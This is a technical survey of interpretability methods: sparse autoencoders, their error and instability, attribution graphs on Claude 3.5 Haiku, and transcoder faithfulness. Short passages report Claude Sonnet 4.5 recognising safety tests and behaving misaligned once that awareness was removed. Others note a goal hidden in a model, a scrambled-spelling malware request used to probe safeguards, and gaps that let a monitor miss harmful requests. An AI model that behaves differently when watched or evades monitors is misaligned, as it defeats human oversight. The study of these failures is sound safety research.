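To build a probe or a steering vector, researchers must first choose a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of directions from the activations alone, and researchers then inspect what activates each one. An SAE also depends more on the linear representation hypothesis than a probe does, because it treats the entire activation as a sum of a few such directions. Anything that doesn't fit this form ends up in the reconstruction error.

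### From an activation to a few latents

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one location, usually the residual stream at one layer. They then train a second, much simpler network on these activations:

1. The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, which gives a score for every latent, or entry in the dictionary. There may be millions of latents, far more than there are numbers in x.
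2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. TopK keeps the k highest scores. A threshold rule keeps every score above a cut-off, which training sets separately for each latent.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its latent's direction and adds up the results.
4. The loss measures the squared distance between this sum and x, and training adjusts both matrices to reduce it. With a threshold, the loss also includes a penalty for each active latent, because otherwise keeping them all would give the best reconstruction.

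In symbols, with b and c for constant vectors and λ for the size of the penalty (zero for TopK):

z = sparsify(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3.1, 4.2), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and the constants are zero, the scores are 3.1, 4.2 and 5.22. TopK with k = 1 keeps only 5.22. The reconstruction is 5.22 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.13, 4.18), so one active latent reproduces both numbers with little error.

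Early SAEs enforced sparsity by penalising the total strength of the active latents, which also pulled every strength towards zero. TopK avoids this, but whether a latent is active depends on the scores of all the others. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE trained on GPT-4o with k = 64. For monitoring, the researchers replaced TopK with a threshold so they could compute each latent separately.

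The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity but has no term for meaning. Researchers hope the directions that give short, accurate sums are also the concepts the model uses. They adopted SAEs largely because single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, though they disagree about how often.

### Runs on production models

In 2024, two companies showed that sparse autoencoders work on large commercial models, though those models are now several generations old. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

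Many of the latents responded to recognisable and fairly abstract things. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another fired on errors in code in several programming languages, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. When the researchers forced this latent to a high value on correct code, the model reported an error that did not exist.

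The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. In that dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. This left about 12 million latents in use.

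Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) largely solved the problem of dead latents in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024. To do this, they initialised the encoder with the decoder's directions and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. When they trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, only 7% of the latents were dead.

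They also found that the error follows a power law plus a constant as the dictionary grows, so adding latents helps less and less and never brings the error to zero. Their fitted formula for GPT-4 levels off at about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 16% with 512. They suggest that the constant might come from noise or from some other structure in the activations that few latents can capture. For the same number of active latents, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

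Reconstruction error is an incomplete measure of quality because a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with a direction for every possible activation, could reconstruct each one perfectly using a single active latent.

### Converting the error into lost training

Researchers usually judge how much the error matters by how much worse the model predicts text with the reconstruction in place. Many papers report the result as the share of the loss recovered, with an activation of all zeros as the baseline:

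loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

By this measure, the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. Setting the residual stream to zero destroys the model's performance, which makes the denominator very large, so an SAE can score close to 100% and still raise the loss. For example, if the loss were 2 in the original model and 12 with zeros, an SAE that raised it to 2.18 would score 98.2%.

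A 0.18 rise in loss is large for a language model. The losses of Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B differ by roughly 0.3, and the larger model has nearly seven times as many parameters. Average loss changes slowly because most tokens are easy to predict, while many abilities matter only on a small share of tokens. If a model loses a skill it needs on one token in 200, and its loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 5, its average loss rises by only 0.02.

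Gao and colleagues therefore converted the loss into training compute. They found that a model of the same kind would need only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place.

Most discussions still cite this figure, partly because outsiders rarely have the scaling curve needed to calculate it for other models. It covers only one SAE at one layer. Researchers who trace a computation through several layers need an SAE at each, and the errors may accumulate. Models with the same loss can also have different abilities. GPT-4 with a reconstructed layer may keep knowledge that a model with a tenth of the training never had, and fail at things that the smaller model does easily.

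One way to reduce the damage is to adapt the model to the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) does this by training small adjustments to the model's weights so that the model works better with the SAE's reconstruction. This is reasonable for someone who wants a model that runs on interpretable features, but the explanation then describes the adjusted model, not the original.

### What the error contains

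Researchers sometimes call the unexplained part the dark matter of SAEs. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined it in 329 publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 (with 2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 247,000 activations from ordinary text and, for each SAE, fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation. This splits the error in two:

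linear error = Bx

non-linear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. This is surprisingly high, and it means that SAEs consistently fail to reconstruct certain parts of the activation space. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance in most cases. Large dictionaries also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as small ones.

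In the middle layers, the two parts behaved differently as the dictionary grew. The table shows values, as percentages of activation variance, from the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents.

| Latents | Total error | Linear error | Non-linear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31.1 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| 131,000 | 25.1 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| 1 million | 21.9 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
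| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

All of the improvement with larger dictionaries comes from the linear part, which suggests that this part contains the concepts missing from a small dictionary. The non-linear part stays roughly constant, although it did shrink somewhat with larger dictionaries in the other layers examined.

Engels and colleagues ran two tests of whether the parts differ in kind. One uses the fact that when perpendicular vectors are added, their squared lengths add too. Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength 2 when present and another, perpendicular to it, with strength 3. Its squared length is 4 with only the first, 9 with only the second and 13 with both, so a linear probe can predict it by adding 4 and 9. Linear probes predicted the squared length of the full activation almost perfectly, which supports the linear representation hypothesis.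 They also did well on the linear error but noticeably worse on the non-linear error.

In the other test, they trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's error. The SAE for the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower when a language model tried to describe them. These differences are consistent but small, so they don't show that the non-linear part has no ordinary features. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so the non-linear part isn't harmless noise either.

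Here, "non-linear" means only that a weighted sum of the activation's entries cannot predict this part of the error. The model may still represent concepts linearly, because the SAE's cut-off can itself make the error non-linear. For example, a concept might lie along a single direction with a strength between 0 and 4, while its latent activates only above 2. The error is then 1 at strength 1 and 1.9 at strength 1.9, but drops to zero at 2.1. No linear function has this shape, even though the concept is linear.

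Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from a poor choice of latents by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the non-linear part almost unchanged. However, the search had to use the same number of active latents as the encoder, and the non-linear part shrinks when an SAE can use more. Some of it could therefore consist of many weak features that the sparsity rule excludes. Using SAEs at earlier points in the network helped a little more, predicting 4% to 14% of the non-linear error.

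### When a feature is a curve

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curved representation without error. For the weekday circle, four latents, one for each of the positive and negative directions along two axes, can reconstruct every point in the circle's plane. None of the four would correspond to a day, and a researcher would have to look at them together to notice the circle.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied a different risk, that one curve might take up most of the dictionary. When they trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after the SAEs had dozens of latents.

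Suppose a curved feature is present on 10% of tokens, and one more latent would reduce its error by 0.1%. That latent would lower the average error by 0.0001. A latent for a new concept that appears on one token in 100,000 would remove all of that concept's error but lower the average by only 0.00001. Training would therefore use the extra latent for the curve, although the rare concept would be more interesting to a researcher.

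In general, training has to divide N latents among the features so as to minimise the total loss:

total loss = Σ_i p_i L(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N

Here p_i is how often feature i appears and n_i is the number of latents it gets. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on one feature falls as n^−β. The number of discovered features then grows in proportion to the dictionary size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large contains only five times as many features. In one simulation with a single very common curved feature, 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents tiled the curve.

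Real SAEs may well avoid this problem. The circle in the experiment was hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, as it would if a concept could vary in strength, the SAEs stopped tiling. They used about two latents per dimension, and adding more didn't help. The researchers consider this the more realistic case and the best argument that curves are not a serious obstacle to scaling.

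Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Latents that tile a small curve should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, but very few latents in the model's SAE dictionaries did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-identical neighbour. In the one they examined more closely, those neighbours were all dead, and many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a curve there and then stopped. They leave open whether tiling is a problem in practice, since nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a large model's features.

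### Whether the latents belong to the model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. An SAE that recovered the model's own variables should learn much the same latents each time. They found similar inconsistency in three language models, and TopK SAEs were less consistent than SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

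More recent work makes this instability look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly fired on rare, superficial patterns.

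The unstable latents were also less arbitrary than they seemed. In artificial data with known features, different runs found the same subspace but divided it into different latents. A plane shows why this is unavoidable, because infinitely many pairs of axes describe it equally well and the data give no reason to prefer one pair. A concept like the weekday circle may therefore have no true set of latents, even though it lies in a definite plane.

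The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Presumably a large random set happens to include directions close to many concepts, and the texts that activate any direction most strongly will often have something in common. A good score on these tests is therefore only weak evidence that training discovered anything about the model.

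A latent with a clear meaning may still fail to fire on some texts that fit that meaning. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts it missed. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten texts similar to 15 that had activated a latent, then counted how many of the new texts also activated it.

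In a dictionary of 1 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most latents fired reliably on new texts similar to those that had originally activated them. But of 1,347 latents that were easy to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts on which a latent fires, also fell as dictionaries grew. These figures may well be optimistic, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost four fifths of the latents in the 1-million-latent dictionary, mainly those that fired too rarely or needed a longer stretch of text.

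One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has latents for both mathematics and algebra, the sparsity rule discourages activating both on a text about algebra, so the mathematics latent may stay off. The same could happen to a latent for harmful requests if a larger dictionary had separate latents for particular kinds of harm. Someone who monitored only the general latent would then miss requests involving those kinds of harm.

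### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained and published the Gemma dictionaries used in several of these studies. In 2025 it gave SAEs lower priority, and in December it stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. The team explained both decisions in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, without knowing how useful an SAE with a given error would be. Tests on concrete tasks were more informative, but the results were mostly disappointing. A classifier based on a few SAE latents generally did not handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary linear probe, although the researchers had predicted it would. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team mentions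 one partial exception, a study in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, though not on purely English data.

Another comparison involved Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to behave perfectly in a set of safety tests but had often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. SAEs did not do better than this simple vector, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), uses the same case to argue that researchers should test their methods on specific safety-related tasks.

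The team still regards SAEs as a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for. Researchers studying false answers came across latents that fired on the names of people and things the model had learned facts about. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer about something unfamiliar, or decline a simple question it could have answered. Researchers have also used SAEs to uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model.

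This division of labour is expected, because a probe learns from labelled examples of a concept, while an SAE has to cover everything in the activations without labels showing which parts matter. Comparing them on a concept that has already been named and labelled therefore favours the probe. But many safety questions involve such concepts, and for these the extra work of training an SAE has so far brought little benefit.

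*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects to the new standard itself. It argues that interpretability has overheads that simpler methods avoid, so comparing methods on task performance selects for those that score well, not those that lead to understanding. A reply to the DeepMind post makes the related point about curiosity that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team says that ambitious work should also have to prove useful on tasks, not that it should stop.

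Defenders of SAEs can also point out that, as the DeepMind team notes, larger dictionaries keep capturing concepts that were previously part of the error. This is consistent with the shrinking linear error in Gemma. It is reason to expect further discoveries, but as with the London boroughs, the lack of a latent does not show that the model lacks the concept. The team also reports similar strengths and weaknesses in transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation.

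### Training a model to be decomposable

Another option is to build the dictionary into the model before training it. In 2025, DeepMind's team saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough for the largest models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence to the contrary so far in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, which learns to fill in masked words instead of predicting only the next one.

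The researchers first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the matrix that produces the logits. It writes the final vector as a sum of named concepts and a remainder for whatever the list does not cover. Because only a matrix multiplication follows, each concept's contribution to a logit is exact:

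logit = contributions of named concepts + contribution of the remainder

Users can change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept directly. Training also includes a loss for recognising the labelled concepts and encourages the remainder to hold different information from them.

In the Steerling experiments, the module made models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow across a thousandfold range of training compute. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The module makes up 4% of the model at 8 billion parameters, and its share would fall below 1% in a very large model. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Some of that gap may be due to less training rather than the concepts, so the scaling experiments are better evidence of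 how the concepts affect performance.

But the exact sum covers only the final step. The layers below the concept module are ordinary transformer layers, with the usual softmaxes and activation functions. The module can show that "legal risk" raised the logit of a word, but not how the layers below computed "legal risk" or whether that computation was sensible. An unexpected ability that is not on the list of concepts would have to pass through the remainder, which is as hard to interpret as any other activation. A model with 8 billion parameters is also still small, so the claim that the penalty stays fixed in the largest models is an extrapolation.

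## Attribution graphs built on a simplified copy of the model

A sparse autoencoder can show that an activation contains a concept, but not how the model computed that concept from earlier ones. The latents of one layer affect those of the next through thousands of MLP neurons, each with its own non-linear response. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored replacing an MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to produce the MLP's output from its input with only a few latents active at a time. Researchers can then compute the link between two latents without working through the neurons.

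Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used this idea to trace how a model arrives at a single token. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the latents involved and the strength of the links between them. They developed it on an 18-layer research model and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Building the copy and the graph

1. Train the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
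2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs and leave the attention heads as they are. This gives a replacement model.
3. Choose one prompt, run the original model on it, and fix the copy's attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run.
4. At every layer and position, add back whatever the transcoders got wrong, as a constant. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph, and the copy's output now matches the original's exactly.
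5. Compute the edges, which give the direct effect of each node on each later one.
6. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

In symbols, with a_k for the strengths of the latents that read at layer k, the transcoders' estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

After step 4, the only non-linear part left is the threshold that decides whether each latent is active. The edges into a latent t therefore add up to its total input:

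edge from s to t = a_s · w_st

input to t = sum of all edges into t

Here w_st is the sum of the contributions from every direct route from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a latent for Texas has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If latents for "capital" contribute 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4.0, and half of it comes from the Texas latent.

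Adding back the error in step 4 would produce a match even with untrained transcoders, so the match is not evidence of their quality. The replacement model from step 2 is a fairer test. With 10 million latents, the research model's copy chose the same most likely token as the original about half the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. For Haiku, the largest dictionary had 30 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

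### Replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes have no inputs. A path traced backwards from the answer therefore ends either at a token in the prompt or at an error node, where the explanation stops. Ameisen and colleagues measure how often this happens with two scores:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens.
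- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens and not from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes.

If every node gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens, completeness is 0.80 regardless of path length. The replacement score falls as paths get longer, because each step loses a fifth of what remains. It is 0.80² = 0.64 for two-step paths and 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.41 for four-step paths.

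Ameisen and colleagues give these values for one example prompt:

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. As a rough check, 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40. The cross-layer version's advantage in replacement score may therefore come almost entirely from its shorter paths. This advantage is a real improvement only if the original model's computation takes equally few steps.

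*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are much smaller than Haiku, and the prompts differ. The scores also ignore signs, so two strong edges that cancel each other count as much as two that reinforce each other.

Pruning lowers completeness further. In graphs for one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. Ameisen and colleagues use the middle setting by default, which can still leave a graph with thousands of edges.

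### From Dallas to Austin

The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of some capital. The two paths meet at latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut, so the model seems to use it and the longer route at once.

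Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the "name a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. For a stricter test, they made a second graph from a prompt about Oakland and found the California latents in it. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents, the model answered "Sacramento".

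The swap is good evidence because the model gave the particular new answer that the graph predicted. Measurements on the latents themselves are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the experiment keeps the attention weights fixed, so the effect of one latent on the next follows almost automatically from the weights used to draw the edge. Only effects further along the path, and above all on the output, can prove the graph wrong. The researchers also often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values to change an answer, because setting them to zero did too little. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

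The method has also shown Haiku planning a rhyme in advance, an ability that next-word training does not obviously require. Asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a latent for "green" changed the probability of the final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such latents in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoders may have had no latent for the planned word.

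These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Why the model attended where it did

Because step 3 fixes the attention weights, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved, which is sometimes the most important part. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention heads picked out that token because it had followed "Aunt". Older methods had already explained this behaviour in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method could count as a step backwards here.

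The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to the tokens around "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Looking further, the researchers found three latents that seem to fire on correct options, and interventions confirmed that these latents affect the answer. Much of the rest of their account is conjecture. Lieberum and colleagues had earlier found a similar limit when studying the letter-copying heads in Chinchilla.

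Tracing attention is harder because an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from each token, and each vector is a sum of contributions from many latents:

score = Σ_s Σ_t a_s a_t u_st

Here s runs over the latents at one token, t runs over those at the other, and u_st is a fixed weight for the pair. With about 100 active latents at each token, this gives 10,000 terms for each head and pair of tokens. Several heads may also contribute to the same function, and the scores still have to pass through the softmax.

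CLT-Forge still fixes the attention weights. Draye and colleagues list attention as an important next step and plan to address it using an approach published in 2025.

### Missing and inactive latents

A graph can also fail because the transcoders lack the right latents. In one test, a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to the request, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They think this is unsurprising for such unusual text. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards write unusual text on purpose, so the graphs may be least informative for some of the most important prompts.

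The graphs also omit inactive latents. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people suppress them. When the model invents facts about someone, the explanation may be that these "can't answer" latents were wrongly suppressed, but the graph would not show them. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works when someone already suspects which comparison to make.

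### From one prompt to a general rule

Each graph describes one prompt, and it can be hard to tell how much of it applies to other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents became more specific as the dictionary grew, so a larger dictionary would probably make this problem worse. The researchers deal with it by grouping related latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and involves judgement.

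Some weights between latents are the same for every prompt and could in principle reveal general rules. But many of the largest weights connect latents that are never active together, so they have no effect on the model's behaviour.

Addition was an exception because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each latent was active. For 36 + 59, one set of latents estimates the size of the answer, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91.

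The complete set of sums also showed that some labels were wrong. The researchers had relied on ordinary text examples and labeled a latent for "6 plus 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect such errors to be much more common for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

### A mechanism known in advance

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on the years task in GPT-2 Small, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out much of the mechanism in 2023. Certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. The mechanism depends heavily on MLPs, so it should suit transcoders well.

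Goodfire's cross-layer transcoders had about 590,000 latents, and the replacement model agreed with GPT-2 on 59% of tokens. The graph did contain relevant latents, several of which were active before large numbers in ordinary text. But their effects on the answer often looked unlike the known mechanism:

- The latent with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790.
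- Another had an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and a third only for 1711.
- A fairly influential latent did the opposite of the task and promoted small numbers.

Goodfire considers the replication broadly successful because the transcoders revealed relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the original study. They also revealed a previously unknown latent that promotes even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, is active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

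The result is mixed evidence, though, that the method recovers a mechanism. Someone who didn't know the answer might well conclude that GPT-2 uses a collection of special cases, when the neurons come closer to a general comparison. This may be partly because Goodfire took all the latents from the graph for 1711. Goodfire also measured each latent's effect separately, and many narrow latents might together produce something like the general rule.

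### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can match a layer's output and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary experiments, shows how this can happen. The network to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input p, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that recognises p and writes out the whole answer:

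contribution = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active latent replaces three. The original network does not treat p specially, so the explanation is false even though the output is right.

The difference appears when the input changes. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, and no other latent responds. On p itself, the latent correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. If the first input drops to 0.5, the network returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the latent returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Anyone relying on the transcoder would think that the three numbers depend on each other.

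Olah largely removed the false latent by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in each input affects each output. This may be harder in a real model, where a transcoder could match the Jacobian with latents that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also suspects that an exact match is undesirable when a model spreads each concept over many neurons.

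*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) finds that cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps. For example, a network's first layer might check whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer might check whether both are true. If each value is 0 or 1, both are true for only four inputs. Four latents in the first layer could each detect one of these inputs and write the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The graph would then leave out the intermediate checks.

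The usual penalty favours such shortcuts. In the version used by Ameisen and colleagues, it depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all of a latent's output vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents, each writing one of these vectors, would have a total of 4. The 2026 paper also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models. The replacement score will tend to favour the shorter account even if it is wrong.

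Ameisen and colleagues noticed the risk themselves. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders show latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The graph built with cross-layer transcoders doesn't show this.

In a broader test of the copies across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. That is fairly good, but it mostly concerns whether an effect is large or small. When the researchers made the same change in the copy and in the original, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers attribute this partly to the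 fixed normalisation divisors. They fixed the attention weights in the original as well as in the copy, so the test leaves out any further disagreement that changes in attention would cause.

### Editing one fact

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) tested what happens to a graph when the model changes but the transcoders do not. They altered one fact at a time in Gemma-2-2B using MEMIT, which makes a small change to the weights of several MLPs. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then made a graph for the edited model with cross-layer transcoders trained on the original.

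On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 (the median over 20 edits), but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts that the edit should not have affected. The transcoders had therefore become much less useful for the edited fact, but completeness barely reflected this.

An edit can lower the two scores by different amounts. Suppose the influence on the answer passes through a chain of five steps, each with 95% of its input from latents or tokens. Completeness is 0.95 and the replacement score is 0.95⁵ = 0.77. If the edit lowers one step to 58%, completeness falls only to about 0.88, because the other four steps are unaffected. The replacement score falls to 0.47, because all the influence passes through that step. Real graphs have many branching paths, but these figures are close to what Friedman and Song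 measured after an edit (0.85 and 0.47).

They also tried retraining the transcoders on the edited model using Wikipedia text, but the scores barely recovered. Training stopped after 100 steps, when the transcoders were already doing as well on this text as they had on the original model. One changed fact has almost no effect on average performance on Wikipedia text, so training on text about the edited fact might still help.

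The graphs still helped somewhat in finding the change. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the newly active latents included some for Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes, while latents for the Louvre and the French Revolution dropped out. Across 24 edits, activating the highest-ranked new latents in the original model raised the logit of the new answer more than activating an equal number chosen for their influence in the graph (typically 9.98 against 5.90). For suppressing the old answer, choosing latents by influence, the simpler method, worked about as well or better. However, the raw comparison of graphs picked out far too many nodes. Over 500 edits, about 94% of the nodes in the edited model's graph had been inactive before, but only 14% had increased in activity by clearly more than the changes seen on unrelated prompts.

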